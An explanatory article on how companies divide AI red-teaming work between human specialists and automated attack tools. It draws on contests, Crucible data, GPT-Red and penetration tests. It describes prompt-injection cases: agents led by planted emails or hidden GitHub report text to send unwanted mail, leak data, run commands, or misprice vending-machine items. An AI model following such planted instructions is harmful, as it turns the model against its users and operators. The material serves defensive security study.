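# Human specialists and automated tools in securing AI systems

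## Securing an AI system and the work of specialists and tools

An AI system consists of a trained model, the program that feeds it text, the data it can look up, and the accounts through which it acts. Securing the system means finding ways an outsider or a dishonest user could turn it against the people it serves, then blocking them or limiting the damage. Specialists use their knowledge of how AI models fail and how attackers think to find or fix weaknesses. Software can also do part of the work by sending attacks and recording which ones succeed. Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do. In automated red teaming, software chooses, sends and refines the attacks.

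An AI assistant connected to a company's email illustrates most of the subject's basic ideas. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage. Employees ask the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, find an invoice or answer a supplier. It can read their messages and send new ones.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 63 real products of this sort. According to them, the model chooses each action based on the developer's standing instruction, the employee's latest request, the mail fetched so far, which can change at each step, and the available tools, such as searching, sending and deleting. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only an employee's address, and so controls part of the mail but none of the other inputs. He wants to obtain private mail or make the assistant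 send or delete something. A description of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want is called a threat model.

### Where an attacker can reach the assistant

The model itself is one target. An employee might jailbreak it by wording a request so that it writes a fraudulent letter that its developer has forbidden it to write. He might also type text that overrides the company's own standing instruction, which is called direct prompt injection. Prompt injection is any text that makes a model disobey the company or user it works for. Writers on the subject often confuse it with jailbreaking, which gets around the developer's rules.

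A second way for attackers to get in is through the text that the assistant reads, which requires no account at the company. An injection is indirect when the hostile text is in a web page, file or email that the model processes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration with a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on the user's behalf. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Criminals have begun to try the same method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the AI assistant.

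How much harm a successful injection can do depends on the assistant's permissions. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, names a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a channel for sending data out. An email assistant has all three by design. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on a simple rule in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which is that when a model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company wouldn't let a stranger send email from its accounts, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is sound, but it makes the assistant less useful, since answering strangers is part of what the company wanted it for.

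Attacks on AI systems can also exploit flaws in the ordinary software around them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Researchers at Aim Security showed that one email, which nobody had to click on, could make Copilot leak internal data. The AI-specific step was getting the email's instructions past Microsoft's injection filter. The other steps exploited web engineering weaknesses: a link filter with a gap in it, a display that loaded images automatically, and a trusted Microsoft service that would forward requests to outside addresses. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before publication, and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral treat it as the first case of its kind in a working product, while Willison calls it a variant of something already seen in a dozen products.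 Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Copilot weakness that chained one AI-specific flaw to two classic web bugs. Microsoft rated it critical, according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

### How a model's weaknesses differ from ordinary bugs

A conventional software flaw usually behaves the same way every time, so a programmer can reproduce it, trace the cause, and write a lasting fix. Flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce and fix, partly because the models' outputs vary between runs.

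Suppose a planted email has a 2% chance of working each time the assistant reads it. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Fifty independent tries still leave a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and it takes about 150 to bring that below 5%. An attacker who sends the email to a long mailing list is likely to succeed at least once.

An attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, means little unless the reader knows whether testers counted attempts or scenarios. A scenario is one test case, which consists of a system, a task, a place where the attacker can write, and a harmful goal. If attackers keep trying, a success rate of 2% per attempt can become close to 100% per scenario.

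Attack success rates can differ widely depending on whether they count submissions or teams. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant that could send mail. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the main phase were retrieved, got past the defences and triggered the action the attacker wanted. But in the level where the attacker had to extract a confidential figure from someone else's email, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat GPT-4o-mini behind a text filter, and 17% beat it behind all the defences combined.

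The input is also natural language, which has no grammar that separates instructions from information. David C compares the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix the cause of that attack because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and he thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist. Blocking known phrases has limited effect because there are endless ways to say the same thing. Filtering email is even harder because legitimate emails are full of instructions. In the contest, the text filters caught only 60–68% of the attacks that worked in the main phase. A second model, prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection, caught 99% but cost much more to run.

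A fix also may not generalise. The contest organisers wanted adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes in response to the particular defence, so they told participants how the defences worked, strengthened the defences, and ran a second phase. The original text filter caught 60% of the working attacks in the first phase but 42% in the second. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, fell to under 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks but 32% of those in the contest. Still, nobody in the second phase succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by every defence at once. Because the second phase changed several things together, Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say which change produced this result.

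### Four kinds of tool

The tools differ in how much they do without a person, and the scanner is the least independent. It sends a fixed list of known attacks and reports which succeeded. It is easy to rerun after every change to the system, but it can't find attacks that aren't on the list, so the choice of list matters a good deal. Meta SecAlign's two results are, in effect, replays of two different lists, one of templates and one of attacks written by hundreds of people.

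A search program goes further by refining its attacks. It alters an input, keeps the alterations that bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants, and repeats. The best-known kind uses gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would shift the output. Calculating gradients normally requires full access to the model's internals, which most commercial systems don't give, so a company that rents its model from a supplier can seldom use this method. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's AI red team, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better.

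An attacker model is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to attack another model. Prompting one takes only a capable model and good instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the contest's successful attacks into twelve families and then write 500 new ones. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. These rates are roughly a lower bound, because the attacker model received no feedback with which to revise its failed attacks. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming framework, combines prompt collections with attack strategies that include such revision.

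A trained attacker model learns from the results of its own attacks. For Atlas, OpenAI rewarded one for successful attacks and let it try each draft on a simulated victim, read the victim's full reasoning, and revise the draft before committing to it. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a successor that trains against a group of defending models, which are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. On ten data-theft scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than a GPT-5.5 that had only been prompted to attack, and it used less text. OpenAI also reports that its newest model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker that uses different methods. OpenAI keeps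 GPT-Red for internal use, so most organisations must choose among the less independent tools or train their own.

Each of these tools also needs a grader, the program or model that decides automatically whether an attack succeeded. For the email assistant, this can be as easy as checking whether a message went to the wrong address. Judging the content of a message is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model graders adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity.

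### What a specialist brings

Specialist expertise has four parts, and the email assistant needs all of them.

A tester who knows how models fail can tell which attacks are worth running and under what conditions. For example, the tester has to decide how many emails to put in the test mailbox. In the contest, teams had the least success against GPT-4o-mini when the assistant read only two emails, and the model was easier to mislead when it read ten. Someone who didn't know this might test on a nearly empty mailbox and overestimate the assistant's security.

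Reasoning like an attacker means starting from the harm and working back to a route. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that order because it ties findings to things that could really happen. For the assistant, this means asking how a confidential figure could leak if the attacker can only send mail, then combining small weaknesses until one route works. The people who found EchoLeak did this, and none of the weaknesses they combined would have looked alarming alone.

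A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network or application, draws on conventional security skill. The corresponding task here is checking the components that open the assistant's attachments. In one of the Microsoft team's cases, an AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library, and a malicious file could have given an attacker a way to reach internal resources without involving the model.

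The last part is knowledge of the field in which the system is used. When Wu and colleagues attacked email assistants, generic injection templates succeeded in 5–8% of attempts, while attacks that drew on how mail systems operate succeeded in 74%. Some of that gap may come from hiding the malicious goal better, which is a separate skill. They then built the knowledge into an automated tool so that others could use it. Other field knowledge is harder to build into a tool. If a clinic uses the assistant, for example, somebody with medical training has to decide whether a tampered summary of a patient's message is dangerous or merely wrong.

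### A short history, to the end of 2024

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for traditional security flaws and for ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. Red teaming of generative models took shape in 2022. Early that year, OpenAI had outside experts test its image generator DALL·E 2 by hand. Researchers at DeepMind, including Ethan Perez, created an early attacker model by having one language model write test questions for another. A group at Anthropic published a large study of attacks by human testers. The term "prompt injection" dates from the same year.

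In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON, in partnership with the White House, held a public red-teaming challenge in which participants looked for single prompts that would make models misbehave. The term "red teaming" remained loosely defined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) argued that presenting the practice as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, returned to DEF CON a year later and found a more careful exercise, in which participants had to show that a flaw was statistically likely to recur and judges read reports by hand throughout the weekend. Most people there now took "AI red teaming" to mean testing by prompts. CSET warned that prompt testing cannot replace attacking the surrounding software, which needs different expertise.

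OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024) describes using manual, automated and mixed methods together. Outside experts brought knowledge of different languages, professions and regional politics, and helped decide what to test. Automated methods could generate many attacks, but tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. To address this, OpenAI rewarded an attacker model for differing from its own past attacks as well as for succeeding.

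### What to assign to whom

The tension in that account remains. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) convened a workshop on how to scale up red teaming while keeping human expertise at its centre. The company with the email assistant has to decide who or what will do each job: choosing the harms that matter, writing the scenarios, producing the attacks, grading the results, examining the servers and libraries, and checking whether a fix has held. Each job could go to staff in various roles, a tool, or outsiders who come through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for weaknesses they report.

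A tool can take over a job once someone has defined success in a form that a program can check. Even GPT-Red works this way, since each of its training scenarios specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. As CSET points out, an automation framework can't determine which failures its users should look for. A company that leaves everything to tools will therefore measure harms that somebody else thought of, perhaps for a different product. If it leaves everything to specialists, it will run too few tests to notice an attack email that works one time in fifty. Jobs that either could do, above all producing the attacks, are harder to assign, and for those the company needs to know how people and tools perform against the same target.

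## Choosing between people and tools for attacks on the model

Four studies measure how well people and software attack AI models, and their headline results conflict. In one, people together broke every scenario, while a search program broke 69%. In another, an attacker model succeeded 84% of the time and people 13%. Differences in what each percentage counts and how many people contributed to it explain most of this conflict.

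### What a success rate counts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of records, from February 2024 to March 2025, from Crucible, a free practice site that their company, Dreadnode, runs. Users try to make a language model reveal a secret or do something its instructions forbid. The site calls each puzzle a challenge, which is roughly one scenario. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

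The success rate of human attackers depends on whether it is calculated per attempt, per person or per scenario. On brig1, the hardest challenge, users made 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded, but 14 of the 311 people who tried it (about 4.5%) solved it. The success rate per scenario is 100% because at least one person solved it. Across the whole site, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on.

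The owner of an email assistant usually needs the count per scenario, because a leak matters however many attempts it took. The rate per attempt matters more if the company watches for attacks and would cut off a sender after the tenth suspicious message. Comparing people with tools requires the same unit for both and some way to match effort. The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, because a program can make hundreds in the time a person takes to think of one. A very effective tool may therefore have a low rate per attempt.

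### Persistence and the choice of method

Mulla and colleagues report a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones. They counted each pair of user and challenge once, however many attempts the user made. Users used some automation in 347 of about 6,600 pairs.

A gap of 22 percentage points over 347 cases is too large to attribute to chance. Users who automated had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the gap doesn't simply reflect a choice of easier puzzles. Some of those comparisons involve very few people, however. On a challenge called turtle, for example, only four users automated, and about three of them succeeded, compared with 8% of those who worked by hand.

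The comparison is flawed because users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably more skilled, and certainly more committed, than someone who types a few prompts and leaves. Mulla and colleagues' way of sorting the records makes this worse. They had to infer the method from each user's behaviour, so they labelled any session (a run of attempts with no long break) of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual. They used a trained classifier and two language models to help with the less obvious cases. Under these rules, a visitor who gave up after three tries counts as a manual failure. Since 41% of users never solved anything, the 47.6% manual success rate partly reflects how many people lost interest.

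The records do support the claim that making more attempts helps. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for the 868 sessions they classed as automated, which would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the dataset's total leaves about 72 per automated session, still nine times the manual average. One automated session, against a chatbot with access to a database, failed 613 times before it succeeded. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up on that line of attack after a few dozen failures, and this seems right.

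When people succeeded, they were usually faster than automated tools, with a median solve time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, although those medians give a ratio of 7.7. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a user who can solve a puzzle by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program. The times also run from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including any nights and weekends in between. On one challenge, the median was 3.9 minutes for manual solvers and 25.8 minutes for automated ones, but the averages were 321 hours and 0.6 hours, because some people saw the answer at once while others came back to the problem for weeks.

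It therefore makes sense for a person to spend a few minutes looking for the easy weaknesses before a program looks for the rest. Mulla and colleagues go further and recommend combining the two, with people supplying the ideas and software exploring them. Their figures don't support this advice, though it may well be good. Users who mixed the two methods on a challenge succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who automated throughout. The mixed group probably includes many people who turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would lower its success rate.

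### A crowd against one search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested people and software on the same scenarios, which removes the problem of users choosing their own targets. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, mainly aimed to retest 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

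That result matters as much to somebody choosing a tool as the comparison with people does. Meta SecAlign, which did worse in the email contest than on earlier benchmarks, showed an even wider gap here. It let through 2% of attacks from a fixed public list, but the team's search program reached a 96% success rate on the same kind of task.

The search program kept a pool of candidate attacks, had a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrite some of them, and used the target's responses to decide which to keep. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest, which offered a top prize of $8,000 and a further $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The program and the contestants both attacked 29 of the same scenarios, which covered several defences and several underlying models.

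At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, for a collective success rate of 100%, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. Three entrants each attempted all 29 scenarios alone. The best of them had a 75% success rate, and the other two had lower rates than the search program.

The gap between 75% and 69% is a difference of about two scenarios out of 29 (about 22 versus 20). That could easily be luck, since chance alone would move either figure by eight or nine percentage points. The program seems to have performed about as well as the best individual who tried every scenario, and better than the other two.

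Other features of the test complicate the comparison. The search program had the advantage of receiving a filter's confidence scores when it attacked one, whereas the entrants didn't know which model they faced or whether a defence was present. But Nasr and colleagues point out that up to several hundred entrants worked on each scenario, while the program had a single run with no restarts. The entrants also spent uneven effort across the scenarios, so even the individual scores don't measure skill under equal conditions.

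The contest is another example of how much the unit of measurement matters. Only 0.4% of entrants' submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro behind one of the defences. This rate was low partly because shorter attacks earned more points, so entrants with a working attack had a reason to keep shortening it and submitting versions that might fail.

### The arithmetic of pooling

How much of the crowd's perfect score comes from its size? If one attacker succeeds in a scenario with probability p, the chance that n independent attackers all fail is (1−p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

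1 − (1−p)^n.

With p = 5% and n = 50, the formula gives about a 92% chance that at least one person succeeds. A crowd can therefore look formidable even though 19 out of 20 of its members fail. About 27 such people would match one specialist who succeeds 75% of the time. On brig1, each user had about a 4.5% chance, so by the same formula at least one of 311 users would be practically certain to succeed.

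The same formula applies to repeated runs of a tool. One run of the search program broke 69% of scenarios. If runs were independent, two together would break 1 − 0.31², or 90%, on average, and three would break 97%, or about 28 of the 29 scenarios, nearly matching the whole crowd. Nasr and colleagues expect that restarts would help the program considerably, because its results varied so much between runs. A company can probably buy two more runs of a search program more easily than it can recruit several hundred contestants.

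The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that attackers succeed independently. Suppose that everyone can break the same 5% of scenarios and no one can break the other 95%. Each attacker still has a 5% success rate, but fifty of them together also break only 5%. The success rate of a real crowd lies somewhere between this 5% and the rate the formula gives.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with support from AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models for a share of $40,000. The targets were agents working with tools such as email, code editors and browsers. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and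 leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

Entrants' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the reported results. If they had spread those attempts evenly, each scenario would have had about 324, and with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts that they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or 30.

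The roughly 60 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were clustered in certain scenarios because entrants chose where to spend their time, they reused what had worked, and some scenarios were easier than others. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, but many of those on Opus 4.5 were in scenarios where someone had already succeeded.

Repeated runs of a tool have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. If the search program missed nine scenarios because its language model never writes the kind of attack that would work there, further runs will miss them too. The 97% for three runs is therefore best read as an upper estimate. Varying the runs, for example by changing the attacker model or the starting pool of attacks, should bring the results closer to that figure, for the same reason that fifty people with different backgrounds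 are more useful than fifty who learned from the same tutorial.

Extra queries help an attacker more when each attempt can draw on the results of earlier ones. OpenAI tested an attacker model in two setups with the same number of tries. In one, the model made its attempts independently, and OpenAI counted whether any succeeded. In the other, it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The second setup had higher success per scenario, and its advantage grew with the number of tries. The pooling formula leaves out this advantage because it gives every attempt the same chance of success.

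### How much a few people contribute

The formula also treats every attacker as equally able, but the competition suggests that ability varies widely. The top 50 entrants, about a tenth of the total, made roughly 88% of the successful attacks, or about 150 each. The other 414 averaged two or three.

This may not reflect greater skill, because effort was just as concentrated as success. The top 50 by number of attempts made about 88% of them. If these were largely the same people as the top 50 by successes, their success rate per attempt was close to everybody else's, and they stood out because they kept trying. Attempts were also concentrated on Crucible, where the busiest user made 37,698, nearly 18% of the site's total.

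Attacks that work in many scenarios are better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording and found five groups that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The four groups that covered the most scenarios each came from a single person, a different one for each group. The fifth came from nine people and covered three scenarios.

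Four people out of 464 therefore supplied most of the widely reusable attacks. However, Dziemian and colleagues found the groups after the fact, and entrants may have been adapting techniques that were already in circulation. Persistence explains this pattern less easily than it explains the count of successes, because writing thousands of attempts doesn't by itself produce one approach that works in half the competition's scenarios.

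Attacks that broke difficult targets were also more valuable. Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of successful attacks and tried each on the other models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company with a few days of a very good specialist's time would do well to use them on its best-defended configuration, since attacks that work there are likely to work on the others too.

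The average contestant is therefore a poor stand-in for a specialist. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about open competitions, where many submissions come from beginners or from people who repeatedly send the same thing. A company hiring one person also can't assume it is getting one of the four, though a contest at least shows it who they are.

### A trained attacker model against people

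The strongest claim for tools concerns GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained alongside its defending models using a method called self-play. Each round pairs one defending model with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing a program. The training software picks a harmful goal and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the result until it submits a final version.

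Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. If the attack passes, the defender carries out its task with the attack in place. The software then adjusts both models according to the outcome and starts another round. OpenAI began with GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power for this as for the equivalent training stage of one of its recent products.

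In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With a varied group of defenders, it learned to probe each model for its particular weaknesses, and attacks it found against one often failed against others. This is another instance of the independence problem, but here the designers could address it by varying the defenders.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by building an internal copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and having GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the models in the original. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

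OpenAI ran this test on its own tool and keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders cannot easily repeat it. This matters more because the 13% is hard to interpret. The announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios. The text of the accompanying paper gives the comparison as average attack success rate, but the chart caption refers to scenarios. The two measures can differ enormously, as the brig1 figures show.

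The competition's data fit badly with the scenario reading. Dziemian and colleagues published a breakdown of their sample of successful attacks. They kept at most nine attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, and the sample contains 109 that worked on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios on that model. There were at most 37 scenarios, so they broke at least 35% of them.

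One possible explanation is that 13% is the share of the competition's stored attacks that work on GPT-5.1. Entrants wrote most of those attacks against other models, and attacks on weaker models seldom work on stronger ones. If that is right, OpenAI compared attacks that GPT-Red had tailored to GPT-5.1 with human attacks written mostly for other models. This is a guess from the published numbers, but some explanation of this kind seems necessary.

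The conditions differed in other ways too. The entrants wrote their attacks in late 2025 and divided their time among 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one. GPT-5.1 was included only in the last part of the competition, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Both the entrants and GPT-Red could see how a model responded and revise their attacks, but a program can do this far more often in the same time.

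OpenAI cautions in a footnote to its paper that the result does not show GPT-Red to be universally better than human red-teamers, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. Milad Nasr, a contributor to the paper, was also the first author of the earlier study in which a crowd beat a search program.

The comparisons between tools in the same test are more trustworthy, because the tools faced the same target and scenarios. OpenAI also tried GPT-5.5 with only instructions to attack. When it had to write a single attack without querying the target, its average success rate was about the same as the people's. When it could query the target and revise, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. A company can therefore get much of the benefit without training an attacker model, provided it lets an ordinary capable model query the system under test and revise its attacks.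 On OpenAI's ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier ones but stalled on the harder ones, which gives some idea of what the special training adds.

GPT-Red has also succeeded outside prepared test scenarios. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. People chose three goals for the attack and built a simulation for GPT-Red to practise on. It then achieved all three goals on the live machine: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

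OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, attacks that use images or other media, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. In training on indirect injections, GPT-Red could alter only one tool result or a limited set of files, so it also had little chance to learn attacks that combine text planted in several places.

Automated tools may also fall short at finding new classes of attack, but this is less certain. An early version of GPT-Red found one that OpenAI believed to be new at the time. Other researchers discovered it independently, and entrants in the competition used it with a higher success rate per attempt than any of the other 26 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. A trained attacker model can evidently find an attack its developers hadn't shown it. None of these tests measured how often it would do so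 compared with a good specialist given the same amount of time.

### Dividing the attack work

For the company with the email assistant, these results suggest the following division of work between people and tools, which covers only writing and sending attacks. Whether a reported success is real is a separate question, because graders make mistakes.

| Attack task | Who should do it | Main evidence |
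|---|---|---|
| A first look at a new system | A specialist | Half of the manual solves on Crucible took 1.5 minutes or less |
| Many variations on an attack in a scenario that somebody has defined | A tool | The Crucible session that succeeded on its 614th attempt; the gains that OpenAI saw when attacker models could revise |
| Scenarios that survive one run of a tool | Both: more runs with something changed, then a specialist | The nine or so scenarios that Nasr and colleagues' search missed and contest entrants broke |
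| Attacks over a long conversation or through images | Mainly specialists, for now | The limits that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red |
| New scenarios and new classes of attack | A specialist for the idea, a tool for the variations | The four people behind the most widely reusable attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe |

The evidence is strongest for giving variations to a tool. The results agree across very different programs, from the scripts that Crucible users wrote to GPT-Red. Tools do well here because success in a fixed scenario often depends on the number of informed attempts, and software can make many of them with little effort. The tool has to adapt, however. Nothing in these studies supports relying on a scanner for this, and the two results for Meta SecAlign are strong evidence against it.

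The evidence for giving specialists the attacks that use long conversations or images is much weaker. OpenAI's statement concerns one attacker model at one moment, and none of these four studies compared specialists with a tool on such attacks. A company whose attacker model can hold a conversation or produce images should try it on them. The same company might reasonably give a specialist the job today, because if the tool finds nothing, it will be hard to tell whether the system is secure or the tool is weak.

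Crowds are missing from the table because most companies can't call on one whenever the assistant changes. They are most useful before a major release, when the owner wants to know whether anyone can break a scenario. For routine work, a few strong attackers with different habits do better under the pooling formula than many weak ones with similar methods. Two attackers who each break 75% of scenarios would together break about 94% if their failures were independent. A specialist and a search program probably come closer to independence than two copies of the same program, though nobody in these studies measured how much their failures overlap.

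## Choosing between people and tools for the software around the model

How much harm a planted message can do depends largely on weaknesses in the software around the model, such as excessive permissions, open routes for data and unenforced business rules. Penetration testers worked on such weaknesses long before language models existed. They now compete with AI agents that scan networks, run commands and write up their findings.

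### A system in which every part works

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe tests their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on two proprietary AI products. One was an assistant for repairing code stored on the code-hosting site GitHub. After someone reports a fault and the project's owner adds a special tag, the assistant reads the report, inspects a copy of the code with a small set of approved commands, and proposes a fix.

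Suppose a stranger files a malicious report. GitHub's formatting rules let writers include text that doesn't appear on the displayed page, so the owner sees a harmless report and tags it. The application sends the model the full text, as its designers intended. The model follows the hidden instructions and asks to run commands. A filter lets them through because two of the approved utilities have little-known features that can start other programs.

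The commands run in a container, a walled-off environment on a shared machine. This container allows outgoing connections, so the stranger can take remote control of it. It can also reach storage that holds copies of other subscribers' code. The monitoring system raises no alarm because it looks for suspicious activity from outside addresses, and these commands come from a trusted internal service.

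Each part did roughly what its designers had specified. The model acted on the contents of a report, as intended, and no known training makes a model ignore every instruction planted there. (The filter also had an ordinary bug that let banned commands through alongside approved ones, but the two utilities were enough without it.) The danger came from combining the parts, which let a stranger use the text of a report to start programs on a machine with access to other people's code.

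The developers told Eykholt and colleagues that an owner who tags a report consents to everything the assistant then does. But an owner can't consent to instructions hidden in the page, let alone on behalf of the other subscribers. A model that resisted injection better would make this attack less likely. Blocking outgoing connections or cutting off the storage would limit the damage whatever the model did.

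The other product was a platform where users built their own chatbots. A debugging screen ran any code the user supplied in a container that held internal certificates and kept files from earlier sessions. Because this code ran without involving the model, making the model safer would not have fixed the problem.

Two products are too few to show how common such failures are, though EchoLeak was similar. They do suggest what an automated tool would miss. A scanner could have flagged the open network connection or the stray certificates, but it would not have checked whether a tag amounts to consent. The testers say that having the source code and an infrastructure diagram for the GitHub assistant sped up their work.

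### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft's account covers far more systems in much less detail. By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. The team focused on application security in 2021 and later spent more of its effort on harmful content.

Its five case studies reflect that shift. Testers got a vision model to give forbidden answers by placing instructions inside an image, and built a system that could run a phone scam with a synthetic voice. They posed as distressed users in conversations with a chatbot, and checked an image generator for gender bias by producing 50 pictures from each prompt and labelling them by hand. Only the case of the outdated FFmpeg library concerns the software around the model. The product's developers fixed the problem by updating the library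 and isolating it from the network.

One operation, mentioned only in passing, is a better example of the kind of failure in the GitHub assistant. Testers got a model to reveal the names of internal functions, used planted text to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote the injections by hand and planned the attack around the whole system.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that human judgement is necessary because people have to prioritise risks, design attacks that cross several components, and define new kinds of harm. They add that the work takes professional expertise, knowledge of other cultures, and enough emotional intelligence to judge how a reply might affect someone in distress. Most of these reasons concern a model's output. The important one for the software around the model is the design of attacks across components. People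 have designed such attacks, but that doesn't show that a tool couldn't. The FFmpeg case even favours tools, since scanners routinely find outdated libraries with known flaws.

This is also a team's account of its own work. It reports no success rates and has no comparison group, such as products Microsoft tested with tools alone. The team chose the cases and built PyRIT, so it has some stake in concluding that people should work with such tools. Its recommendations may be right, but the paper doesn't show how much the people added.

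### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison in which ten professionals and several agents attacked a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The network's flaws were real ones that the university didn't know about or hadn't fixed. Each professional worked for about ten hours, received $2,000, and had an account with a student's permissions.

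The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that divides the job among helpers. In this test, up to eight helpers worked at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran two versions for 16 hours each but counted only the first ten hours. Their score for each flaw adds points for its severity to points for the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

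| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| All ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 25.4 to 111.4 each |

ARTEMIS, running a mix of models, came second overall, ahead of nine professionals. The ranking depends on the scoring. Two professionals had 13 valid findings each, but one of them placed fourth, largely because the score deducts points when a tester confirms a flaw without exploiting it. The winner had also explored the network from outside before the official start.

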